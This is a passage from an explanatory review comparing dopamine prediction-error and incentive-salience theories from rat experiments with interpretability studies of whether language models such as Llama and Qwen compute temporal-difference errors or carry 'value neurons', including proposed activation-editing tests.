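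The critic in PPO is a good positive control because the weights of its final layer show which direction its value estimate depends on. If a method can't find and alter value in a critic, then the method's failure in an ordinary language model is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent value. Success in a critic shows that the method can change a value estimate, but not that it can change a choice.

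An untrained network can't solve problems, so an ablation has no skill to damage, but the network is useful for checking a probe. If a probe predicts rewards nearly as well from an untrained network's activations as from a trained network's, the information probably came from the wording of the prompts. For claims about training reward, it is more informative to compare the trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning.

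### Blocking inside a prompt

Within a prompt, a prediction error can change a model's later estimates only by altering activations that later tokens attend to, which limits where an experimenter can usefully intervene. In a standard transformer, an edit made after layer 40 can't affect computation at later tokens in layers 1 to 40. If the model forms its estimates in layer 30, the edit can't change them, even if the signal does matter in earlier layers.

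A model can also look back at every previous round, which a rat can't. It could average the past points whenever it needs a forecast, without ever computing a prediction error. Its answers might still exactly match those of a temporal-difference (TD) learner, so the experiment has to change the model's internal error signal while keeping the text the same.

Blocking works well for this. The prompt could describe a machine whose coloured lamps have made-up names, and report the lamps and points in each round.

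1. In the first phase, dax alone pays 5 points, bem alone pays 0 and gol alone pays 2, over many rounds in mixed order.
2. In the second phase, dax and fip together pay 5, and bem and tup together also pay 5.
3. The experimenter ends separate copies of the prompt with fip or tup alone, and calculates the expected points from the model's probabilities for the next token.

A model that stores only which lamps came before which points should predict 5 for both. An error-driven learner should predict 0 for fip, because dax left no error to learn from, and 2.5 for tup, because tup and bem share the error equally. A model that treats the lamps as a sum to solve should predict 0 for fip and 5 for tup. Blocking, the prediction of 0 for fip, therefore doesn't show that the model uses errors. But the unblocking test requires blocking, so if the model predicts 5 for fip, the experimenter needs a different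 game.

4. Using other prompts, the experimenter finds a candidate error signal and measures how much it rises when a round pays 4 points more than expected.
5. In the last round with dax and fip, at the token "5", the experimenter raises the signal by that amount. The prompt still says 5.
6. With no further edits, the experimenter tests fip, dax and gol in separate copies, and asks in another how many points the last round paid.

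With a learning rate of 0.25, an artificial error of 4 should add 1 point to the prediction for each lamp that was lit.

| What the signal is | fip | dax | gol | Points recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error that drives learning | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| The reward as the model registers it | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| An error that nothing learns from | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| General optimism | Higher | Higher | Higher | 5 |
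| Nothing relevant, but the edit does damage | Erratic | Erratic | Erratic | Often wrong |

Lowering the signal by the same amount should bring dax down to 4 if the signal drives learning. If the intervention were just damaging the model, raising and lowering the signal would probably have much the same effect.

The recall question is the weakest part of the test, because a model could copy the printed "5" even if its later layers had registered 9. A better control, from Usypchuk and colleagues, is to edit every dax round in the first phase as well, setting the signal to a fixed level each time. If that level means "9 points received", dax comes to predict 9 and fip stays blocked at 0. If it means "4 points better than expected", fip gains about 1 point in every edited round of the second phase. Adding a constant to the signal wouldn't distinguish these two meanings, because of the identity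 shown earlier.

Two more versions would test whether the error is necessary for learning and what kind of learning it drives. The first would hold the signal at its no-error level whenever bem and tup are followed by a surprising 5 points. If the model learns from that signal, this should stop it learning about tup. The second, following Sharpe and colleagues, would end the rounds in a neutral word such as "blue", with no points. If raising the signal makes the model expect "blue" after fip, the signal drives learning of associations in general, and "reward prediction error" would be too narrow a name for it.

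If the edits have no effect, the model may be rereading the text, or it may carry the error somewhere else. To check that the procedure can work, researchers could first try it on a small network built to apply the TD rule as it reads, where they know which activation holds the error.

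## Could the signal be motivation instead of a prediction error?

Most of the laser experiments judged what rats had learned by how eagerly they approached a cue or a food port. A rat may approach a cue because it expects food, but also because the cue itself has become attractive. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argue that dopamine's main effect is this attraction. They divide reward into separate processes:

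- Liking is the pleasure of getting a reward, or the immediate reaction that expresses it.
- Learning forms the associations that let an animal predict rewards.
- Wanting makes a reward, or a cue for it, so attractive that the animal will approach it and work for it. The technical name is incentive salience.

Wanting in this sense needn't be conscious, and an animal can want something more than it likes it or expects to like it. The theory is best known for its account of addiction, in which people may crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

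A burst of dopamine at a light that predicts juice could be an error signal that teaches the monkey what the light is worth, or it could reflect how strongly the light attracts the monkey. Berridge and Robinson thought recordings couldn't distinguish the two, so they removed dopamine and measured liking separately from wanting.

### Rats that like food but don't eat it

In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that dopamine produces pleasure. Berridge and Robinson believed it too at first, as they recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. One fact in its favour was that rats with almost no dopamine will starve beside food, although they can still walk, chew and swallow. Perhaps food no longer tasted good to them.

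To find out, Berridge and Robinson dripped solutions into the rats' mouths through a tube, so the rats didn't have to seek anything. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste bitter quinine. Human babies also react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born.

The researchers destroyed dopamine fibres with a toxin and studied 12 rats that afterwards refused all food. Eight had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, the larger part of the striatum. Three of those had also lost more than 99% of it in the nucleus accumbens. The rats reacted to sugar and quinine as healthy rats did, and stronger sugar still produced more signs of liking. They could also learn to dislike a new sweet drink. After it was paired three times with an injection that made them ill, they reacted to it with disgust, as healthy rats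 did.

The normal reactions to sugar are strong evidence against the pleasure theory, but the learned disgust is weaker evidence against the prediction-error account. Berridge and Robinson acknowledge that they didn't test whether these rats could learn to like something new. They also didn't test whether the rats could learn that a light predicts food, which is the kind of learning the prediction-error account mainly describes.

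Wanting can also increase without liking. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which activates dopamine fibres among others, makes rats eat eagerly, but their reactions to the taste show no extra pleasure and, if anything, more disgust.

### Rats that approach the cue and rats that approach the food

A cue usually comes to predict a reward and to attract the animal at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether dopamine reflects the prediction or the attraction. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, separated the two using differences between individual rats. In their procedure, a lever slides into the cage for eight seconds, and then food drops into a tray elsewhere, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, learn to run to the lever and stay with it until the food comes. Others, called goal-trackers,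 go straight to the tray.

The researchers used two lines of rats, one that reliably becomes sign-trackers and one that reliably becomes goal-trackers. Both lines learned their response at about the same rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for both. But the sign-trackers found the lever more attractive and worked harder at another task just to make it appear.

| Measure | Sign-trackers | Goal-trackers |
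|---|---|---|
| Dopamine when the lever appeared | Grew over six sessions | No reliable growth |
| Dopamine when the food arrived | Shrank | Stayed about the same |
| Response after seven sessions on a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, tested without the drug | Had not learned to approach the lever | Approached the tray normally |

In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response moved from the food to the cue, as TD learning predicts. In the goal-trackers it didn't, although they had learned the prediction just as well. The dopamine recordings included only five rats in each group, but ordinary laboratory rats showed the same two patterns. The final test without the drug was important because the drug made both kinds of rat respond less while it was active.

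Flagel and colleagues conclude that dopamine takes part only in the kind of learning that makes a cue attractive. But rats may instead have two learning systems, only one of which learns from dopamine. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* reproduces many of the results with a model of this kind. Dopamine could then still be a prediction error in the system that uses it. The experiment is good evidence that rats can learn to expect food without a dopamine error, but it doesn't rule out a prediction error as the signal in sign-trackers.

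### A repulsive cue that became attractive

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested whether a cue's attraction can change without any new learning. One lever signaled that a squirt of sugar solution was about to enter a rat's mouth, another signaled a squirt about three times as salty as seawater, and a third predicted nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

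After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the 12 rats drugs that made them crave salt for the first time. The next day the levers appeared without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they kept ignoring the third lever.

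The rats tasted the salt again only afterwards, and they now reacted to it with pleasure. Some days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

A basic TD learner couldn't do this. Suppose it has stored a value of −1 for the salt lever, salt is now worth +1, and α is 0.5. The stored value is still −1 when the lever first reappears, so the learner should back away. One taste of salt would raise the value to 0, and a second would raise it to 0.5. Showing the lever without salt would give an outcome of 0 each time, so the value would rise to −0.5, then −0.25, and never become positive. Storing a separate value for each bodily state wouldn't help, because the rats had never been in this state and so couldn't have learned a value for it.

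Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, propose that the brain keeps the learned value but rescales it whenever the cue appears. A number κ (kappa) stands for the current bodily state:

W(s) = r̃(r, κ) + γV(s′)

W is the cue's wanting value, r is the learned worth of the reward, and r̃ is that worth after adjustment for the bodily state. The adjustment takes one of two forms:

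r̃ = κr or r̃ = r + log κ

When κ is 1, both forms give the ordinary TD value. Multiplication works for changes in strength, such as hunger making a food cue more attractive. It fails for salt, because multiplying a learned worth of −1.3 by a κ of 5 gives −6.5, which would make the lever even more repulsive. Addition gives −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31, which makes the lever attractive.

Zhang and colleagues could have let κ be negative, but that would also reverse the order of the rewards. If three sweet drinks were worth 3, 2 and 1, multiplying by −1 would make the favourite the worst. Subtracting 4 from each would make all three unpleasant but keep the favourite as the least bad.

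Each appetite has its own κ, which is why a need for salt doesn't change the response to the sugar lever. The model's main weakness is that it can fit a jump of almost any size after it has been observed, because the modeller chooses addition or multiplication to suit the case and nothing in the equations fixes the size of κ.

A second experiment in the same paper separates learning from wanting by timing. Rats learned that one cue was followed by a second cue and then by sugar. A prediction error should be largest at the first cue, because everything after it is expected. Wanting should be strongest at the second cue, just before the sugar, and rats searched the sugar dish most then. Amphetamine, which increases dopamine, selectively strengthened the response of ventral pallidum neurons to the second cue.

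The ventral pallidum receives signals from the dopamine system, but dopamine neurons are located elsewhere, so a motivational signal there doesn't show that dopamine neurons send one. The salt experiment has a similar gap because it used a slow chemical marker of activity in the dopamine neurons' region and didn't measure their bursts. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. That study measured the appetite for salt itself, so dopamine there could still affect the attraction of a salt cue, but the result makes it risky to attribute the rats' changed response to the cue to dopamine.

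### Can prediction errors explain wanting?

McClure, Daw and Montague (2003), in *A computational substrate for incentive salience*, argue that the two accounts are compatible. They identify a cue's incentive salience with its learned value V, and give the TD error two uses. It updates V, and it also affects what the animal does next. In their model, a rat considers a step, computes the error δ that the step would produce, and takes the step with probability

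P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(δ − b)))

The constant m sets how strongly the error affects the decision, and b is the amount by which a drug reduces the dopamine signal. If m is 2 and a step would produce an error of 1, the rat takes the step with probability 0.88. If a drug makes b equal to 1, the probability immediately falls to 0.5, even though the rat's learned values haven't changed.

This fits an experiment in which rats ran down a corridor for sugar water. Blocking dopamine slowed their running, but they drank the normal amount when the experimenters carried them to the bottle. McClure and colleagues also subtract b from the error that drives learning, so a fully expected reward, whose error should be zero, lowers V a little each time. The model therefore predicts that rats on a low dose will gradually lose interest, and such rats did slow down gradually, as if the food had stopped coming.

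The model can't explain the salt experiment, because its V still changes only through experience. Defenders of the prediction-error account explain the result with model-based learning. A model-free learner, such as basic TD, stores only how good or bad things turned out, whereas a model-based learner stores what leads to what, so it can work out a new value when circumstances change. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, agree that the rats must have known the lever meant salt in particular, not just something nasty. Their paper brings the two camps together, since Peter Dayan also co-wrote the 1997 article that compared dopamine with TD errors.

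To approach the lever, the rats had to combine the taste it predicted with their present bodily state. Their only memories of such strong salt were bad, so a learner that knew the lever predicted salt but relied on the salt's past value would have stayed away. Rats may combine expected taste and bodily state more easily for cues than for actions. Robinson and Berridge point to earlier studies in which rats that lacked salt failed to work for it until they had tasted it again.

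Some cues change value less readily. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats keep approaching a lever after the food it signals has lost its value. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that newer work disputes this. The original finding is hard for the incentive-salience account to explain, because approaching the lever is its standard example of wanting. Dayan and Berridge suggest that bodily needs may change a cue's value more directly than a newly learned aversion does.

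A prediction error can also change immediately if it is computed from model-based values. When the lever appears unexpectedly, the TD error is roughly the lever's value minus the value of waiting. If the rat's present need for salt raises the lever's value from −1 to +1, the error at the lever rises by 2 (with γ = 1) without any new experience. An immediate change is therefore evidence against values that only experience can update, but not against prediction errors in general.

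Dopamine can change in this way. The response can shrink when a food loses its appeal, but it can also grow. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, 2016), rats filled up on either food or sugar solution and then chose between the two. After they filled up on food, their dopamine response to sugar increased. The usual pattern returned when they were hungry again.

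The same dopamine signal may serve both motivation and learning. When rats work for sugar pellets, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens follows the recent rate of reward, and within a trial it climbs as the pellet gets closer, much like the ramps in the maze experiments. Artificially changing dopamine alters the rats' willingness to start work and reinforces the choice they have just made. Schultz, a leading proponent of the prediction-error account, describes dopamine errors as a mechanism that attracts animals to better rewards by teaching them.

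The prediction-error account would be the more fundamental of the two if it could explain the evidence for wanting from its own principles. So far it has needed additions, such as a rule for turning errors into actions and a way of calculating values from bodily states. Incentive salience explains why the rats that like food won't seek it, but it needs a learning process to supply its values, and Zhang and colleagues use TD learning for this. On present evidence, the fast dopamine signal often has the form of a prediction error, but its effects aren't limited to learning.

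### Judging, learning and choosing in a language model

A language model might also use separate mechanisms to judge how things are going, to learn from that judgement and to favour one option over another. Suppose a model is halfway through a failing proof. Its activations might encode that the proof is failing while it carries on with the same method. Or it might switch methods but return to the failed one on the next problem. Evidence for one of these abilities isn't evidence for the others. For example, Jiang and colleagues found that steering an option's value didn't change which option their model chose.

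Language models have no bodily needs, but a prompt can change what an outcome is worth. An experimenter could adapt the salt experiment into a game in which a player opens doors and gets points for what is behind them.

1. Over many rounds in mixed order, the red door always holds a shell, which costs 5 points. The green door holds a stone, which earns 5, and the blue door holds a feather, which earns 2.
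2. One sentence announces that shells and stones have swapped prices.
3. Before any door opens again, the prompt names the three doors and asks for a choice. The experimenter measures the candidate signal at each name, and the probability that the model gives each door as its next token.

| What the signal carries | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value that changes only with experience | −5 | 5 | 2 |
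| The door's present worth | 5 | −5 | 2 |
| General optimism after the announcement | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Swapping the prices is better than only announcing that shells have become valuable, because the signal has to rise for one door and fall for another. The blue door plays the same role as the sugar lever. As in the lottery test, the names should vary between prompts. Adding a final sentence that restores the old prices should reverse the effect.

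A language model can reread the whole prompt, so its choice will probably change at once. That change alone would be weak evidence of anything like wanting, so it is more useful to compare the choice with the signal. If the model switches to the red door while the signal still favours green, the signal isn't guiding the choice and may instead record how each door turned out before. If the signal changes but the choice doesn't, the model may be judging the doors without acting on the judgement. If neither changes, the experimenter should check that the model has understood the new prices.

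If the signal and the choice change together, the experimenter can test whether the signal affects the choice by resetting the signal at the names "red" and "green" to its levels before the swap, without changing the text. One copy of the prompt would end with "The player opens the door that is", and another with "The door worth the most points is".

If the model now chooses green but still names red as the most valuable door, the signal influences choice separately from predicted reward. This result would most closely match wanting as Zhang and colleagues define it, since they allow a cue's attraction to change while the expected reward stays the same. If both answers change to green, the signal is more likely part of the model's estimate of what the doors are worth.

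The rats had a harder problem than this, because nobody told them that salt had become valuable. A closer version would change the player's needs without saying what is now valuable. For example, the red door could lead to lumps of iron, which lose the player points because they slow the player's boat. The prompt would then say that a storm has begun and that light boats will capsize, and the model would have to infer that iron is now worth having.

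Another version would move the first phase into the model's training. An experimenter could use reinforcement learning to teach a small model to prefer the green door, without mentioning points in its prompts, and then give the doors' new point values in a prompt. The old preference would be in the weights, where rereading the prompt can't correct it. If the signal and the choice both kept favouring green while the model correctly named red as the better door, the model would be acting on a learned value that new information doesn't change.

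## Do language models compute prediction errors when a prompt contains rewards?

The main evidence that language models compute prediction errors comes from Demircan and colleagues, who had Llama 3 70B play the two-step fruit game. The model played 100 runs of 30 episodes, each run written out in one growing prompt. The researchers picked its moves at random for the first seven episodes, so that it would see a range of outcomes, and then let it choose. It scored clearly better than chance and often found the best route. A smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, scored at about chance. Researchers call this kind of learning from rewards in the prompt in-context reinforcement learning. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) points out that because the weights are fixed, any improvement must come from the growing context.

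Demircan and colleagues then asked which simple learner best predicts the model's choices. They compared the learners by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Q-learning, a form of TD learning that assumes the best action will follow at every later step, scored 2,729. A myopic version, with γ set to zero, scored 2,864. A learner that repeats its most frequent past moves scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

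Q-learning consistently outperformed the myopic learner across runs (p = 0.001), but the difference on any one choice was small. If the totals exclude the random episodes, Q-learning gave a typical choice a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.54 for the myopic learner. If the totals include them, the probabilities are 0.63 and 0.62.

Q-learning's lead over the myopic learner also has a simple explanation. The first move of an episode never earns points, so the myopic learner has no reason to prefer Left or Right there. Q-learning will therefore fit the choices better if the model's first move takes any account of later points, however the model does this. One reviewer suggested a simpler method, looking up the best episode so far and repeating its moves. Q-learning also fitted the choices better than this look-up rule, which is a more informative comparison.

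### The feature in block 34

Demircan and colleagues looked for prediction errors inside Llama by training a separate sparse autoencoder on each of its 80 blocks, or layers. They used 18,000 activation vectors from the original game and two variants, in which either the points or the routes to the fruit changed halfway through. They recorded the activations at the word "pick", just before each choice, and compared the autoencoders' features with a Q-learner's TD errors. The best-matching feature, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. When the game changed, the feature jumped at much the same moments as the error.

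Luck is an unlikely explanation for the correlation of 0.58, even though it was the best among many features. The autoencoders had 16,384 features each, or 1.3 million in all, but only a few dozen per block were active, so the search effectively covered two or three thousand. If we pessimistically treat each of the 100 runs as a single independent observation, the best of 2,500 irrelevant features would have a correlation of about √(2 ln 2,500 / 100), or 0.40.

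The choice of target is a bigger problem. Demircan and colleagues averaged the TD error over the last four steps, which cover two whole episodes, and they chose four partly because it gave a good "representational fit". Choosing a target to fit the activations raises the correlation. Averaging also obscures when the errors occur, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the error moves from the points to the fruit that predicts them, as it moved from the juice to the light in monkeys.

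A signal that carries only value can correlate this well with a TD error, as the earlier derivation showed. The game reduces this risk, because the errors fade in later episodes, and a feature that followed points or value should then diverge from them. Surprise is a more serious alternative explanation, because it also fades with practice and returns when the game changes. Demircan and colleagues compared surprise with TD error only in a task without rewards.

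Comparing good and bad surprises would tell them apart, but a single feature of this kind of autoencoder can't go below zero. If the feature is at zero when there is no error, it can't drop to register a disappointment. If its baseline is above zero, it can drop, as a dopamine neuron's activity does, but setting it to zero would then imitate a disappointment instead of removing the error. The lottery test would show which case holds, or whether the feature carries a prediction error at all.

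### What the ablations show

When Demircan and colleagues set the feature to zero before every choice, the model scored worse and played less like a Q-learner. As a control, they zeroed the feature in block 34 least correlated with the TD error, and the model's play stayed as close to Q-learning as before. Both procedures replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the control shows that the reconstruction alone didn't cause the decline.

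The control doesn't show that the drop in performance was related to prediction errors. A feature chosen for its low correlation with prediction errors may be barely active, in which case zeroing it changes almost nothing. Removing a feature that carries the latest score, or the fruit the player has reached, would probably make the model play worse too. A fairer control would remove one of those features that is as active as the prediction-error feature.

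The ablation is good evidence that the model uses the information in this feature, but weak evidence that it learns from it. The feature was edited at the word where the model chose its move, so the edit could have disrupted the choice without changing the learned estimates. In the best rat experiments, the laser was off when researchers tested what the animals had learned. Researchers could run a similar test by zeroing the feature during, say, episodes 8 to 15, then stopping the intervention and checking whether the model played as though it had missed those episodes. The unblocking design would go further by adding a prediction error where there was none.

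When Demircan and colleagues also multiplied the feature by −10, features in later blocks matched Q-values and TD errors less well. This suggests that later blocks depend on the feature. But the autoencoder never gives the feature a negative value, so the edit may have disrupted much else in the model.

### Predicting another learner's moves

In the second task, the model read the history of a Q-learning agent walking around a 5 × 5 grid and predicted its next move. The agent got +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. Llama's predictions improved with experience and were better with the true rewards than with random ones.

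Other controls make the role of reward less clear. Removing the rewards from the prompt made no difference while the agent was exploring, and later lowered the probability of the correct move by less than 0.1. Swapping the plus and minus signs did less harm than removing the rewards. Llama may therefore have used the unusual number, whether positive or negative, mainly as a landmark for where the agent was heading.

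The correlations were higher here, and Demircan and colleagues picked four features from block 40 onwards that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. Zeroing them clearly worsened the predictions, while zeroing the least correlated features in the same blocks did little. But the TD error was now averaged over the whole history, which made it even smoother, so any activity that changes steadily as the prompt gets longer could match it. The match was worse for a Q-learner trained on random rewards, but that learner's errors wouldn't settle down in the same way, so this control doesn't rule out a steady drift in activity.

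On a 7 × 7 grid with random starting points, the look-up rule fell to chance, but Llama's predictions stayed close to the agent's moves. Demircan and colleagues take this as further evidence of TD learning. The result rules out copying the best episode, but the prompt states the player's coordinates at every step, so Llama could also have worked out the goal's direction (up and to the right, for instance).

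### TD-like signals without reward

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk among 15 words, arranged in three groups of five with a few links between the groups, and predicted the next word. It reached 24.3% accuracy, where the best possible was 25% because each word had four equally likely successors.

A learner can apply TD learning to this task by predicting visits instead of points. The successor representation M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to word s′ from word s, with later visits counting for less. It has its own TD error, which is a list with one entry for every word:

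δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)

Here s′ is the next word in the walk, and 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for the current word and 0 for the others. Demircan and colleagues found features that matched these errors with an average best correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a measure of surprise. The successor representation also matched better than a table of the probabilities of moving from each word to the next (0.62 against 0.49). Zeroing the best TD feature, in block 64, cut accuracy to 18.9%. The paper reports no control ablation for this task.

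If these signals are real, the model may compute prediction errors about whatever the prompt contains, including points, much as some neuroscientists now think dopamine signals errors about more than reward. The study can't show that one signal carries the prediction errors in all three tasks, because each task had its own autoencoders. Training a single autoencoder on all three would test this directly.

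The comparison with surprise is weaker evidence than it appears from the numbers. Early in the walk, M is close to zero, so the error for "cake" mostly depends on whether the current word is "cake". A feature that simply recognises the word would therefore match the error, but not the surprise measure, which peaks for the next word instead.

A debate about a similar task raises another doubt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models random walks over unrelated words arranged in a grid or ring, and found that the models' activations came to mirror the layout. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a pair of attention mechanisms that together predict B after A if B followed A earlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the 32 attention heads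 most involved in finding that earlier B cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, while disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85%.

The map-like layout could be a side effect of the same circuit. Some of its heads copy information from the previous word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors, added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and recovered the grid. This matters for the successor representation, which we can write in terms of the table of transition chances T as

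M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

The term I stands for the word itself. Adding the neighbours' average to each word gives I + T, which resembles the first two terms of M. Activations could therefore match M better than they match T alone without any TD learning.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They computed a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that separates walks on a grid from walks on a ring. Adding it to the activations during a ring walk moved the model's predictions 45% of the way towards the grid. Adding a random direction of the same length, or one computed from shuffled labels, had almost no effect, and both are better controls than a barely active feature.

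They also copied activations from a grid walk into a ring walk, and the model then favoured grid neighbours that the ring prompt had never shown side by side. But the grid prompt was long enough to have shown nearly all of these pairs, so the copied activations could have contained successors that an induction circuit had retrieved. The steering result is evidence for some general representation of the layout, but not for prediction errors.

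### The case for TD learning, and the replications

Demircan and colleagues found the same pattern in three tasks, and found that removing a single feature changes behaviour. They suggest that next-token training might produce TD learning because tracking what will happen over many steps gives a richer model of a text than tracking the next word alone. They acknowledge that the match with Q-learning is imperfect and that they don't know which circuit produces the signals, though they raise induction heads as a possibility.

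They repeated most of the analyses, though not the ablations, on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The results for the grid and the word walk were similar to Llama's. In the fruit game, both models played worse than Llama and less like a Q-learner, yet their features correlated with TD errors about as well. If a model that learns the game poorly has equally good "TD features", the correlation is weak evidence that Llama learns the game through TD errors.

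### How a transformer could do it

Theory shows that TD learning inside a transformer is at least possible. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, describe a network whose input has one column for each step of experience. The column holds a list of numbers φ(s) describing the state, a discounted list γφ(s′) for the next state, and the reward r. The value estimate is a weighted sum, V(s) = w·φ(s), with all the weights w starting at zero. They prove that each layer has the same effect as one round of TD learning over all n steps in the prompt:

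w ← w + (α/n) Σ [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] φ(s)

Their construction implies that the slot that holds a step's reward at the input comes to hold that step's TD error. For one episode of the fruit game, Left and then Right for 5 points, with γ = 0.9 and α/n = 0.5, V(orange) is 2.5 after one layer, 3.75 after two and 4.375 after three. The player in the first worked example needed one, two and three episodes to reach these values. Over the same three layers, the slot for the last step falls from 5 to 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625.

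This network learns from layer to layer, not over time, so at a single point in the prompt, activity should start at the reward and shrink towards the remaining error in later layers. Demircan and colleagues instead compared every layer with a learner that improves from episode to episode, so their method wasn't designed to find this pattern.

Wang and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. The training didn't require the networks to use TD learning internally, but their weights came close to the construction. This happened only when the tasks varied enough, and not, for example, when every task had the same state descriptions.

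That result is striking, but the conditions were favourable. Wang and colleagues used TD learning to train the networks to output values, and they supplied each state alongside its successor. Their proof covers a simplified kind of attention, though *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends the theory to the softmax attention that standard language models use. Wang and colleagues also prove that transformers can carry out several other learning algorithms, so the fact that transformers can run TD learning is not evidence that Llama does.

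### Learning from reward in other ways

Small transformers sometimes learn from rewards by quite different methods. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to find hidden rewards in new grids and branching mazes after reading a record of another agent's exploration. In the grids, the transformer often went straight to the goal after seeing a single reward, and it did better than Q-learners given the same record.

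In the grids, a probe could read value from the network's activations, but more accurately when value was defined as straight-line distance to the goal than when it depended on the available moves. The network seemed to compute its own position and the angle to the goal, then move in that direction. In the mazes, the probe could read value only within two or three steps of the reward. To solve the mazes, the network marked the remembered steps on the path between the entrance and the reward, and looked up the mark when it had to choose. Neither method needs a prediction error. The first would also work in Demircan and colleagues' grid task, where it would produce activations that correlate with Q-values.

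Language models may also just imitate rewarded answers. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) had models sort texts into many categories and receive rewards for their answers. The models learned best when the prompt kept only the rewarded examples. A model that learns from prediction errors should also benefit from its failures, so this result looks more like copying successes. It is weak evidence, though, because learning that one category is wrong doesn't help much when there are many others.

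Another rival explanation is Bayesian inference over tasks, in which the model uses the prompt to infer which of the many kinds of task from its training it faces. In the fruit game, it might start with several hypotheses about where the points are and drop those that don't fit the results. Like a simple average of past points, this method could produce the same forecasts as an error-driven learner.

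*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two consequences of the Bayesian account in small transformers that choose between options with fixed but unknown payoffs. First, the order of past results shouldn't matter. Second, if the model now has a 60% chance of picking an option, that probability should still average 60% across many continuations the model generates itself. The networks failed nearly every test, even when their choices earned about as much as those of a true Bayesian method. A version that ignored order by design still failed the other tests. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues, which found that GPT-4, Llama-2 and other language models violate the second condition.

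These results count against exact Bayesian inference, but the networks may still approximate it, because a test with 5,000 samples would detect even a small deviation. The results are at most weak evidence for TD learning. A TD learner with a fixed learning rate is sensitive to the order of its inputs, but so is any model that gives extra weight to recent text.

A model may also estimate values accurately but fail to act on them. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo and Pan (2026) studied language-model agents whose actions have consequences several steps later. A linear probe could read the relative values of the possible actions from the agents' activations, even when the agent preferred a worse action. The agents' results improved when a controller used these readings to decide when to adjust the activations. The readings were therefore accurate enough to be useful, although the agents weren't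 making full use of the information. Demircan and colleagues ablated only the TD features, so Llama may not make full use of the features that match Q-values either.

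## Do "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" encode reward or the chance of being right?

The prompt in the fruit game contained points, but Xu and colleagues looked for value and prediction errors in language models when the text contained no score, mostly while the models solved maths problems. The reward is a grader's verdict on the finished answer. Their main experiments use versions of Qwen-2.5 already trained with reinforcement learning on such problems.

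### A few coordinates that predict success

Xu and colleagues trained their value probe by TD learning on the model's own solutions. They ranked the coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe, then disconnected the lowest-ranked. The probe predicted success about as well with 99% of the coordinates removed. They call the remaining 1% value neurons, which is about 36 of the 3,584 coordinates in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

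This shows that a few coordinates are enough, but the discarded ones may contain the same information. Training a new probe on the other 99%, or on a random 1%, would test this. Xu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect few neurons, because the best prediction of a yes-or-no outcome depends on a single number. But that is true of any yes-or-no property of a text, and a network can spread a single number over all of its coordinates.

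The probe's accuracy depends on when it reads the activations. At the last token of a finished solution, its AUC was mostly above 0.8. Before the model had written anything, the AUC averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks.

### Value or difficulty?

Before the model writes its first word, its activations are the same for every attempt at a question, so the probe gives the same reading whether the attempt will succeed or fail. That reading can only reflect how hard the question is for this model. Simple clues to difficulty should therefore predict success too, and Xu and colleagues tried the simplest, the length of the question. The table gives the AUC of each method on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and ARC, a set of school science questions.

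| Model | MATH500: value neurons | MATH500: question length | ARC: value neurons | ARC: question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Question length scores 0.62 on average, close to the value neurons' 0.67, and it beats them on both benchmarks for the smallest model. The comparison also favors the value neurons, because their scores come from whichever amount of pruning worked best. If Xu and colleagues chose that amount using the test problems, some of the remaining gap is due to luck.

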